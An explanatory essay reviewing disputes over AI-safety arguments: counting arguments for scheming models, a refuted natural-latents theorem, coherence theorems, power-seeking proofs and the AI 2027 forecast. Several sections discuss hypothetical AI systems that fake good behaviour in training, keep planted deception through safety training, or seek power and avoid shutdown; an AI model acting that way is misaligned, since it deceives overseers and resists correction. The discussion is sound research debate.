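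For a real network, the nearest thing to a program is a *parameter setting*, a choice of values for all its weights. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections rearranges the weights but leaves every output the same. Hubinger said he would be happy to count parameter settings, but didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do it. One of his critics in the thread agreed. Belrose thought a correct calculation would have to start from the actual probabilities with which developers choose a network's initial weights, and saw no reason to call that a counting argument.

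By then most participants agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer for overfitting, but they disagreed about whether anyone defending the counting arguments had ever counted functions. Hubinger said he had never believed in doing so. Critics pointed to his talk, in which he compared three kinds of well-behaved model to Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. He described essentially one Christ, who wants exactly what God wants, and a huge number of Pascals, who behave well only because they fear punishment and could care about anything. Critics argued that if he had been counting parameter settings, there should have been many Christs too. When an audience member asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or parameters, Hubinger had answered that he usually meant one or the other and that they were pretty close.

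Nobody had defined what counted as one model in the question "How many models?" A listener asked about this during the talk, but the answer didn't seem to matter until Belrose and Pope built an argument that depended on it. A reader who had seen a draft of their post complained that the published version replaced a clear explanation of the difference between functions and parameters with a general attack on indifference. Belrose didn't think the change had weakened the argument, but it removed a point on which Hubinger would have agreed.

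### Restaurants, golf and a murder

Carlsmith replied early the next morning. He welcomed the criticism and said it would be very good news if the arguments for scheming all turned out to be bogus, but he wasn't convinced that the parody refuted his hazy argument.

Carlsmith imagined a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. All we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday. It seems sensible to think he probably had Chinese food, and if we treat the restaurants as equally likely, the chance is 91 per cent. Then we learn that Bob recently played golf, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his leisure, but Carlsmith didn't see why we should stop using it to guess where he ate. Similarly, he thought it would have been reasonable to expect neural networks to overfit before anyone had seen how they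 behave.

The restaurant example is persuasive partly because of what we know about towns. A town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants has them because many people eat at them, so the number of restaurants is evidence of what diners choose. The number of goals someone can think up isn't evidence of which goals training will produce.

His other example is harder to answer. One of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and we have no clues. Nobody designed the town to pick murderers at random, yet most people would put the chance that a given resident, Mortimer Snodgrass, is the murderer at about one in a thousand. If the principle of indifference is simply false, as Belrose and Pope held, they need to explain why it seems to work here. Belrose suggested talking in person and mentioned tentatively planning to write a philosophical essay on the subject.

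Carlsmith also asked what the success of neural networks implies about schemers in particular. It shows that training prefers some kinds of network to others, but an argument for safety must also say which kinds and show that schemers aren't among them. Simple networks are an obvious candidate. In his report, Carlsmith had already complained that people were often vague about what "simplicity" meant and how training would select for it. Hubinger used it to mean the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. Depending on the definition, a preference for simplicity could make schemers more or less likely.

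### A score cut from +9 to +1

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users reassess older posts, and posts from 2024 became eligible at the end of 2025. Zack Davis disliked much of Belrose and Pope's post but was inclined to give it "a very grudging +9". He thought its central point, that counting goals seems to imply that networks shouldn't generalise, was important and underappreciated. He also said he didn't understand the corrected counting arguments, and asked for help understanding why, if training favours simple goals, people should reason as though it selected one at random from a huge set of equally likely goals.

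Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of the same thing. Many more statements begin "The goal is" and end in an arbitrary word than end in "helpfulness". But "The goal is" is also a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and if the program stops there, whatever is in memory can fill the gap. As in the 10-bit example, a shorter specification leaves more bits free, and the counting argument is based on the number of ways to fill them.

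Byrnes also explained why schemers differ from networks that overfit. A sufficiently capable model with any goal can give the right answers in training, because that is the best way to serve the goal later. Davis had objected that deception is complicated, since it needs long-term planning. Byrnes answered that concerns about scheming are about powerful AI systems, which are assumed to be able to plan, so the difficulty of learning to plan is irrelevant.

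Davis cut his score to +1. He said he had assumed, without stating it, that neural networks favour programs that run quickly as well as short ones. Deception takes extra computation at run time, because a deceptive program has to keep track of both the truth and its false story. Byrnes had granted that this was some evidence against scheming, though possibly very little.

This is one of the few places in the dispute where someone clearly changed his assessment because of a comment. The comment revealed a hidden empirical assumption without an experiment, but the exchange left open whether the assumption is true.

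Davis continued to object to the idea that these arguments count anything. Most lottery tickets lose, so yours will probably lose, but this inference relies on every ticket having the same chance. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its probability of heads is within about 0.03 of 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong. Davis asked what counting adds if we weight possibilities by their probability.

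A commenter replied that you can always count the possible goals and then multiply by the weights. The commenter took the real claim to be that most of the probability lies on bad goals under every weighting that seems reasonable. Davis thought this argument proved too much, because it would also predict failure in a case where training had worked. In 2023 Lauro Langosco and colleagues had described an AI that learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level, where the coin had always been during training, instead of learning to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. The AI learned the intended rule, although astronomically many strange rules would have fitted the new levels just as well. Byrnes answered that such a simple system couldn't scheme, so its good behaviour was little evidence about a system that could.

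Davis seems right about the word "counting". In the 10-bit example, changing one length from 4 bits to 7 reverses the answer even though the list of goals stays the same. Such an argument needs evidence about lengths, or about whatever corresponds to them in a real network, and calling it a counting argument makes that evidence sound less necessary than it is.

### The dispute in 2026

On 22 May 2026, a participant in a seminar on superintelligence posted a new criticism of counting arguments on LessWrong. It drew on Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on its edge) is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The question has no answer until we specify how to choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two end points at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along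 a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

The author compared lists of possible AI goals to map projections. A Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as big as Africa, and describing future minds by their goals might exaggerate the share of some kinds of minds just as badly. The author concluded that counting arguments justify uncertainty about what an AI will want, but not confidence that it will kill everyone.

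One reader objected that this only moves the problem up a level, because friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any way of describing them. The author called that a counting argument about counting arguments. The reader then argued that, of all the weight settings that would make an enormous network superintelligent, surely only a tiny fraction would make it friendly. The author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for something as clever as a mouse would produce an animal with legs, yet evolution regularly produces clever animals with legs because it doesn't sample sequences at random.

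Nearly all of the reader's final estimate comes from beliefs about training rather than from the count of possible goals, as the reader more or less acknowledged. They put the chance that a superintelligence with random weights is friendly at 1 in 10 to the power of 9,999, a number they said they had made up on the spot. They thought training on ordinary data might raise the chance to about 20 per cent, and further training to perhaps 50 per cent.

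When pressed, the author agreed that counting gives some evidence and said this was probably a difference from Belrose and Pope. That view is close to the one Carlsmith took of his hazy counting argument in 2023. After more than two years, people were still rediscovering the same objection and many of the same replies.

### What the commenters settled

Carlsmith had noticed the weak step in the strict argument before Belrose and Pope wrote about it, and warned in his report that training might favour one kind of model. A commenter pointed out that their post opened with the strict argument, which Carlsmith didn't endorse, and dealt with the hazy one only near the end. Pope replied that the criticism applied to both, because both assume something close to equal chances. His reply works better against the strict argument, which requires schemers to be the most likely outcome, than against the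 hazy one, which requires only that they be likely enough to worry about.

Commenters also caught an overstatement in the title, the phrase "no evidence". Barnett, who had argued with MIRI's researchers about human values the previous autumn, replied on the EA Forum within hours. He thought both of Carlsmith's arguments were weak but that "no evidence" was too strong, and that the post's figure of 0.1 per cent was far too confident for systems nobody had built. Belrose defended "no evidence" as a normal way to describe a negligible amount. Another reader searched the EA Forum for titles containing the phrase and found only this post and Pope's earlier one about evolution. A commenter who largely agreed with the post also thought the title was wrong, but the authors kept it.

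Commenters had more success with smaller corrections. Barnett had used "scheming" for any AI that lies to gain power, including one whose training directly rewarded lying. A commenter explained that Carlsmith's definition was narrower, and Barnett withdrew part of what he had said. Hubinger had worked on an experiment in which safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. He wrote that it had "empirically disproved" the idea that training naturally gets rid of deceptive reasoning. A critic objected that planted deception may be easier to preserve than deception that arises by itself. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but maintained that the experiment was the best evidence available.

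Commenters quickly found faulty probability reasoning and exaggerated claims, as the hypothesis predicts. They also found several hidden assumptions that it predicts they will miss. Besides those about running time and the number of non-scheming goals, one was that a trained network keeps its goal in a separate "slot", so that one goal could replace another while everything else stayed the same. Belrose and Pope questioned this, arguing that such a design would be wasteful and that training was unlikely to produce it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that evolution also shapes whole organisms at once, yet they have distinct organs. Carlsmith had mentioned in his report that other people's analyses assumed a goal slot.

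Identifying these assumptions did not establish whether they were true. Belrose had never seen anyone make a counting argument using an existing mathematical approximation to the behaviour of very wide networks, and challenged Hubinger to make one. Such an argument would at least be about neural networks rather than strings of bits. Hubinger replied that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it was hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties of a network.

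## Proofs and counterexamples that exposed missing conditions

The dispute over counting lasted so long partly because nobody had a calculation about real networks that others could check. Readers can check a published proof line by line, but they can still miss an error. In October 2025, two readers showed that a theorem posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum about two months earlier was false. They had worked through the proof and believed every step before a computer search contradicted the theorem.

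### Concepts that two minds can share

The theorem came from work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on whether different minds, such as a human and an AI, will describe the world with the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about what they can observe but explain it with different hidden quantities, and examines when Alice can be sure that hers translate into Bob's.

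A hidden quantity of this sort is a *latent variable*. If you roll a die that may be loaded, its bias is a latent variable, because you never see the bias itself but use it to explain the rolls. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once you know the latent, the observations tell you nothing more about each other. If you know how the die is loaded, the first 500 rolls don't help you predict the next 500.
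- *Redundancy*: each observation alone is enough to work out the latent. One small patch of a photograph of a bike may be enough to tell you the bike's colour.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the same temperature (redundancy), and distant chunks are independent once the temperature is known (mediation). Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent satisfies mediation for the same observations, then Bob's latent determines Alice's.

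Real cases are nearly always approximate. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. From the second batch, she can almost always tell which side was more common in the first. Her remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the unknown result of a fair coin toss.

Redundancy also has a looser form, in which a single observation must tell you as much about the latent as all of them together, even if it doesn't settle the latent. In one commenter's example, the temperature affects both whether your bathroom mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Seeing a foggy mirror doesn't tell you the exact temperature, but once you have seen it, looking at your skin tells you almost nothing more. The temperature is then a *stochastic* natural latent. A *deterministic*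 one meets the stricter condition, so you can work it out almost exactly from either observation. An example is whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves. On 22 August they posted a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. The proof relied on a theorem from their earlier post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

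### The resampling theorem

Wentworth and Lorell measured how nearly a condition holds using the *KL divergence*, the average penalty for predicting with a distribution Q when the truth follows P. To calculate it, you divide each outcome's probability under P by its probability under Q, take the natural logarithm, and average the results, weighting each outcome by its probability under P. The divergence is zero only when P and Q match. If a coin is fair and a forecaster gives heads 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.51, but if the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the forecaster thinks it is fair, it is 0.37.

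In the bathroom example, resampling keeps the mirror and your skin as they are but replaces the true temperature with one drawn at random from the distribution of temperatures given the state of the mirror alone. If you know the state of the mirror, you learn nothing more about the replacement from your skin, because the draw ignored it. The theorem addresses the reverse question of how much more you learn about the replacement from the mirror if you already know the state of your skin.

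For the original temperature, Wentworth and Lorell assumed that the mirror and the skin each add little once you know the other, with an error of at most ε. According to their theorem, the error for the replacement is at most 9ε. The proof had three steps:

1. *Shrink the errors.* Replace the latent with one that equals it with probability p and is otherwise blank. A blank carries no information, so every error shrinks by the factor p and the ratios between errors stay the same. You could shrink any counterexample in this way, so it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
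2. *Turn the errors into distances.* When P and Q are very close, the KL divergence is roughly 2Σ(√P − √Q)², where Σ means adding up over all outcomes. The sum is the square of an ordinary straight-line distance between the lists of square roots.
3. *Add up the distances.* Start with the temperatures that the mirror suggests. Move to those that the mirror and skin suggest together, then to those that the skin suggests, then to what the skin suggests about the replacement. Each move covers an average distance of at most √(ε/2), so the whole trip is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring that and doubling it gives 9ε.

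### Why the second step fails

In step 2, Wentworth and Lorell expanded the KL divergence in powers of δ = √P − √Q and dropped the third and higher powers, because δ goes to zero as the errors shrink. But dropping them is safe only if δ/√P is also small, which means that the ratio Q/P is close to 1 for each outcome. Step 1 shrinks P along with δ, so δ/√P can stay large.

Jeremy Gillen, who found the flaw with Alfred Harwood, explained it in a comment with a two-outcome example. P gives the first outcome probability zp, Q gives it zq, and the second outcome gets the rest. As z shrinks, δ goes to zero, but z cancels out of δ/√P, which equals (√p − √q)/√p. The third-order term depends on the cube of this fraction, so it stays constant however small z becomes.

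The authors first responded that the flaw was not obviously fatal, because the expansion multiplies this term by P, which goes to zero. P does go to zero, but the second-order term they had kept shrinks at the same rate. Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.005. For small z, the KL divergence is about 1.81z, while the formula in step 2 gives 0.81z. Even when z is one in a million and both numbers are tiny, the formula is too low by a factor of more than two. A small enough q can make that factor arbitrarily large.

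In their next update, the authors agreed that the approximation needs Q/P to be close to 1 and that their shrinking does not ensure this. Step 1 is correct, and the formula in step 2 is a good approximation when its condition holds, but the proof fails because step 1 produces distributions that don't meet that condition.

### How two readers found the flaw

Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof without looking for one. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), they recalled starting a project on natural latents to get experience with the proofs. They had planned to try for the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before the project began, so Gillen and Harwood decided to understand that proof and improve its bounds instead. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days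 making sure of it.

One of them gave more detail in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The pair had gone through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. They wanted numerical evidence that a number smaller than 9 was possible before trying to prove it, so they had a computer look for bad cases. It found counterexamples to the theorem. The commenter was "totally convinced" that this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in the code before starting to doubt the proof.

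It was reasonable to suspect rounding errors, because the bad cases put nearly all the probability on one outcome and tiny amounts on the rest, and the pair's ordinary numerical code did occasionally make such errors. They repeated the calculation in SymPy, a software library that can work to any number of digits, and the violation remained. Their first published counterexample had a ratio above 10, while the theorem's limit was 9. SymPy itself had a bug that sometimes lost precision without warning, and the pair later switched to Mathematica.

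Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches, also with nearly all the weight on one outcome. Their post included a plot of search results, from which they guessed that the true limit was about 8ε and that 4ε might be achievable. Both teams at first attributed the results that contradicted the theorem to numerical error, because they trusted the proof.

An earlier commenter had come close to finding the flaw. They wrote that step 1 felt like magic and that they were "kinda suspicious" of it, but that everything else made sense. The authors replied by describing how they had thought of the trick. The comment doesn't count as identifying the flaw, because the commenter didn't say what was wrong, and step 1 is valid. But asking what else shrinks when the errors shrink would have led directly to it.

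Commenters on the later post that depended on the theorem offered congratulations and asked some good technical questions. One had been annoyed by the part of the proof that came after resampling and had tried several ways to avoid it. The reader who wrote the mirror example had read only the opening recap. No commenter questioned the resampling step, which the post justified by citing the earlier theorem.

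Finding this error required no empirical evidence. The post included the expansion containing δ/√P, and a sufficiently suspicious reader could have noticed what happens to that fraction. The authors missed it, and so did two readers who had studied the proof closely enough to try to improve it. They knew where to look only after the search produced a case that the theorem ruled out.

Wentworth and Lorell then modified the pair's code, using probabilities around 10 to the power of −90, and found that they could keep increasing the ratio by raising one parameter. Gillen and Harwood had worked out an example overnight in which the ratio goes to infinity, so replacing 9 with 900 would not have saved the theorem. One of the new examples also gave a ratio of about 3.4 against the sum of all three errors, with mediation added as a further condition. The authors' earlier searches had suggested that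 adding mediation brought this ratio down to about 1.

In their fourth update under Gillen's comment, Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80 per cent confident that the flaw was fundamental and fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". It did less damage to the *Natural Latents* paper, whose main theorems concern deterministic natural latents and don't need resampling. But Wentworth and Lorell had lost their reason for thinking that they could ignore stochastic natural latents without losing much.

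### Repairs and a new proof

The authors first tried to keep the KL divergence and change what they measured with it. One of their conjectures was that if you force a distribution to satisfy several such conditions one after another, the total error is at most a fixed multiple of the separate errors. Lorell refuted the most general version with a numerical search. The authors then proved a version for the two redundancy conditions, in which the total error is at most the sum of the two separate errors. This version didn't restore the old theorem because it measures the error from the original distribution rather than the resampled one.

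On 31 October 2025 Lorell posted a replacement that uses a different measure, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This is the mean of two KL divergences, that of P and that of Q, each taken from the average of P and Q. Its square root behaves like a true distance, in that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. This holds for errors of any size, so Lorell could add up the distances without shrinking or approximating.

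The new theorem also covers mediation. The two original redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂, where ε₁ belongs to the observation used for resampling, and the original mediation error is ε₃. After resampling, one redundancy error is zero, the other is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)². If all three original errors equal ε, both bounds are 9ε, the same multiple as in the theorem that failed.

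A commenter guessed that the KL divergence had caused the trouble because it weights each outcome by its probability under the distribution taken as true. A value of the latent may be so rare under the original distribution that a large error there adds little to the divergence, but resampling can make that value much more common. The Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises a mismatch in both directions.

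Lorell wasn't sure the new measure was the right one and admitted it looked somewhat ad hoc. Another commenter warned against choosing a measure for its convenience. They argued that the KL divergence is asymmetric because it measures how badly a false distribution models a true one, and that anyone who wishes it were symmetric probably wants something else. The choice of measure depends on what the authors want "approximately the same concept" to mean, so a proof can't settle it.

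One reader remembered the earlier counterexample and had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write code to look for one to the new theorem. The code tried a few examples, then searched more systematically, and found no counterexample. The reader had not read the code or tried to understand the theorem in depth, and said that writing the comment took longer than anything else. The search was also badly suited to finding the kind of failure seen in the old theorem, because it raised any probability below one in ten billion to that level, while the worst examples against the old theorem used numbers about 80 orders of magnitude smaller.

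Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original conjecture, that a good stochastic latent implies a good deterministic one, and reported in January 2026 that it looked true. When each observation had two possible values, the best deterministic latent they could find never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They had nearly proved this for the most symmetrical case but had no good ideas for a general proof.

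They had also proposed a way to prove the conjecture. They knew how to build a deterministic latent whose error is at most the smallest of three quantities: the information the two observations share, the uncertainty left in the first given the second, and the uncertainty left in the second given the first. If no stochastic latent could have an error much smaller than that minimum, the conjecture would follow.

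A commenter showed that this fails in general. The counterexample uses two strings of 20 random bits whose first 10 bits are identical and whose last 10 are independent. The shared 10 bits are a perfect natural latent with zero error, yet all three quantities equal 10 bits. Harwood and Gillen's side thanked the commenter for pointing this out. The commenter found a missing condition in a few lines, without a computer. The claim was much simpler than the resampling proof, and the authors had presented it as something to try.

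On 11 August 2026 Lorell posted a proof of the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof took about a month of work with language models. It shows that, for any finite observations, there is a deterministic latent with at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic one. Contributors soon reduced the multiple to 698 and then to 96. One of them also showed that it can't be lower than about 1.948, so the earlier searches, whose highest values were around 1.82 to 1.84, had again missed the worst cases.

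So the conclusion that Wentworth and Lorell announced in August 2025 was true, apart from the size of the constant, even though the resampling theorem they based it on was false. One reader of the new proof worried that an AI might have proved something other than what Lorell intended. Another had independently written a formal version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell posted, and connected the new proof to it. A proof checker doesn't verify that the definitions match what their author meant, so people still had to read them.

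### Agents that avoid sure losses

Gillen and Harwood found a condition that had been missing for two months. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley criticised an argument that alignment researchers had repeated for more than a decade. The argument relies on expected utility, which is the average of the values an agent puts on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It says roughly that if an agent's choices aren't consistent with maximising expected utility, someone can lead it through a series of trades, each acceptable to it, until it has something worse than it started with. A capable AI would avoid such losses, the argument concludes, so we should expect it to act like an expected utility maximiser.

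People supported this by citing "coherence theorems", often without saying which ones. Thornley looked up the usual candidates and found none with the required conclusion. The best known, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that if an agent's preferences meet several axioms, you can describe its choices as maximising expected utility. Losses don't appear in the theorem, and one of its axioms is *completeness*, which requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

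Suppose an agent has no preference between a violin and a telescope, and still has none when £1 is added to the violin. People often respond this way when comparing very different things. If the agent were exactly indifferent, the extra £1 would make it prefer the violin. No single scale of value fits this agent, because the telescope would need the same score as both the violin alone and the violin with £1, yet the agent prefers the violin with £1 to the violin alone.

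A trader might try to exploit the agent as follows:

1. The agent has the violin and £1. The trader offers the telescope for both, and the agent, having no preference, accepts.
2. The trader offers the violin without the £1 in exchange for the telescope. The agent again has no preference, so it may accept.
3. The agent has the violin and has lost £1.

Thornley answered with a rule that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the violin with £1 at the first step, so at the second step it refuses the violin alone and keeps the telescope. It loses nothing by its own standards, even though its preferences are still incomplete. The rule requires the agent to remember its earlier choices.

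Some commenters replied that Thornley had confused coherence theorems with representation theorems, which show only how to describe preferences that already satisfy certain axioms. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition of a coherence theorem from the people he was criticising, and that none of the theorems they cited met it. The objectors had a point about the two kinds of theorem, but their distinction doesn't produce a theorem that meets the definition. The term "coherence theorem" had been undefined, so nobody could check the claim until someone specified which statement the term referred to.

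A different objection is that an agent can fail to take available gains. Critics had used it against Wentworth's view that a market can be a better model of an intelligent system than a single agent. Suppose Alice and Bob accept a deal only if neither loses by it. A visitor offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The visitor then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. Taking both deals would have left each of them $2 better off.

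Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this if Alice and Bob don't know that the second offer is coming, because refusing it leaves them with nothing they like less than the first deal. An agent that maximised their total money would have accepted both. If Alice and Bob do know about the second offer, they can agree in advance to take both. In June 2023 Wentworth and Lorell argued that the parts of a system with incomplete preferences would want to make such agreements, which would push the whole system towards complete preferences. That August Sami Petersen supported the other side with a proof that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a rule that keeps it from choosing a plan worse than another available one. The dispute is now largely about what the agent can foresee and whether its parts can make binding deals.

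People had noticed this gap long before Thornley. Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that completeness was realistic, and the economist Robert Aumann published a theory of utility without it in 1962. In 2019, Wentworth described on LessWrong an agent that won't swap mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. He noted that no utility function over toppings describes this agent, and that it needn't lose anything. Thornley made the missing condition hard to ignore by comparing the popular claim with what the theorems said. This didn't require formal work, and anyone with the references could have done it ten years earlier.

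### Power-seeking in optimal and trained policies

Alex Turner and colleagues wanted to test an old intuition that an AI with almost any goal would try to gain power and avoid shutdown, because both help with most goals. In 2021, they published a proof that this holds for *optimal policies* in many simple environments, and they stated the theorem's conditions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal one earns the highest reward possible.

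They defined an agent's power in a given state as the average reward it could earn from there by acting optimally, taken over many possible reward functions. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads only to shutdown, and the right door leads to a choice of three other final outcomes. Each outcome gets a random reward between 0 and 1. The reward behind the left door averages 0.5. Behind the right door the agent can take the best of three, which averages 0.75, so going right gives it more power.

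The right door is also usually the best choice. With random rewards, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up should go right three times in four. Turner's theorems are more general and don't need random rewards. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with that of each other outcome in turn gives three reward functions that favour the right door. The tendency to go right comes from this symmetry in the environment.

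A trained policy can differ from an optimal one. Suppose a network starts with a strong tendency to choose the left door, earns a reward of 0.4 each time, and never tries the right door. Training can reinforce that tendency even if one of the outcomes behind the right door gives a reward of 0.9. In common training methods, the reward mainly affects how strongly an update makes the network's recent actions more or less likely. The theorems don't address whether the network then wants reward or anything else.

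The paper itself acknowledged this gap, so commenters did not have to discover it. It said that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results did not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner also pointed out in 2021 that the tendency depends on what is rewarded. If an agent is rewarded for its whole history of actions and observations, and equally many histories are possible after either door, the right door has no advantage. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, had raised a related problem for coherence arguments in 2018: any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories.

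In 2022 Turner argued that we should not expect trained networks to pursue reward, and he co-wrote a second paper on power-seeking that extended the earlier results beyond optimal policies. In 2024 he wrote that the habit of treating reinforcement learning as producing reward-maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. He described both power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments, much like the arguments about schemers that Belrose and Pope had attacked.

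Turner came to think that the important question was how much of the space of possible network weights leads to power-seeking, which is far harder to answer than how many reward functions favour it. He changed his mind without a counterexample, and his theorems about optimal policies still hold. Unlike Gillen and Harwood, who had to explain an impossible number, he had to reconsider a limitation that he and his co-authors had already put in writing.

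## Re-running forecasting models and repeating published studies

A simulation forecast or a paper about an experiment leaves much of its working in code and data that few readers open, unlike a published proof. People found some of the faults in such work only by running it again.

### How the AI 2027 forecast worked

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and what governments do determines whether it then kills everyone. It came with five research appendices and a set of simulations. The group said that hundreds of people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts. Nearly a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

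One appendix forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, roughly an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Its main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, relied mainly on the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR had measured 11 models and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024.

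The simpler of the two forecasting methods starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and goes like this:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain quantity from a range that the forecaster has chosen. The central value for the current doubling time is 4.5 months. For the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, it is 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) or 10 years (Lifland).
2. Choose a growth curve. Each forecaster gave a probability of about 40 per cent to steady doubling and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.
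3. Work out how much progress it takes to reach the required horizon, and add a few months for the AI to become cheap.
4. Go through the calendar day by day, counting each day as slightly more than a day of progress because AI is already helping with the research. This bonus grows as the AI improves.
5. Repeat many times and plot the dates.

### The superexponential curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this appendix after working through the roughly 300 lines of code. The appendix described the superexponential curve in one sentence and gave no equation, so titotal derived one.

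The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. The first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which stays below 45 however large *n* is. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number.

That isn't necessarily a fault, as titotal acknowledged, because the simulation stops using the curve once it reaches the required horizon. The more serious problem is that the starting value matters so little. To get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 months, or about 250 working hours, the horizon has to double about ten times. Before any bonus for AI research, that takes 45 months with steady doubling and 29 months on the superexponential curve. If today's AI could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, steady doubling would take another 13 years, but the superexponential curve would take only another 15 months.

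A Reddit user had tried this in the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. A forecast that people took to be an extrapolation from METR's measurements should have depended much more on what AI could currently do.

The result also depended heavily on the 10 per cent figure, which the forecasters had fixed without giving a range or explaining the choice. They did give several reasons for expecting acceleration of some kind. One was that companies used to hold finished models back for longer before release. GPT-4 reportedly waited seven months, and Grok 3 about one. But titotal pointed out that if older models were finished well before their release, progress from them to newer models took longer than the release dates suggest, so correcting for the delays makes recent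 progress look slower.

### Running the curve backwards

The simulation only ran forwards, so titotal ran it backwards and compared the result with METR's record. Without the bonus for AI research, a superexponential curve can fit the record well. The best fit started at 9.5 minutes, with each doubling taking 8.4 per cent less time than the last. But the forecasters applied the research bonus to a curve that was already accelerating, and the resulting central curve didn't match the record at all. They also applied the bonus to the "exponential" runs, so those grew faster than exponentially.

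The bonus also implied a larger past speed-up than the estimate behind it. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster in 2022–2024, and the model started from a central value of about 10 per cent. When titotal extended the model's formula back to 2022, it implied that progress had become 66 per cent faster since then.

A good fit wouldn't have shown that the superexponential curve was right either, because a different accelerating curve, also with three adjustable numbers, matched METR's 11 data points just as closely. By 2030, when the fitted superexponential curve gives an infinite horizon, the alternative gives a horizon of a few months.

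### A curve the code never used

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins by estimating when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering. In the appendix, an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores put that date between early 2026 and early 2027.

The code didn't use this curve. It used ranges the forecasters had typed in themselves, which were September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland said the curve had informed these estimates. At first titotal called the write-up false for leaving out the ranges, then found them in one of its tables and apologised. But titotal still thought most readers would assume the fitted curve fed into the forecast.

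A graph on the website was also misleading. It showed a smooth curve rising through METR's data. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on *AI 2027*, shared versions of it and compared new AI models with it. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, but the model used 10 per cent. Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the model and was meant only as a rough illustration of it. He then plotted simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the graph did not represent them.

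### What the forecasters accepted

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They accepted that the graph was wrong and dropped the argument about release delays. They agreed that RE-Bench, partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon paper, perhaps didn't belong in the model. They also promised to explain that the "exponential" runs accelerated and that they had used their judgement to adjust the RE-Bench dates.

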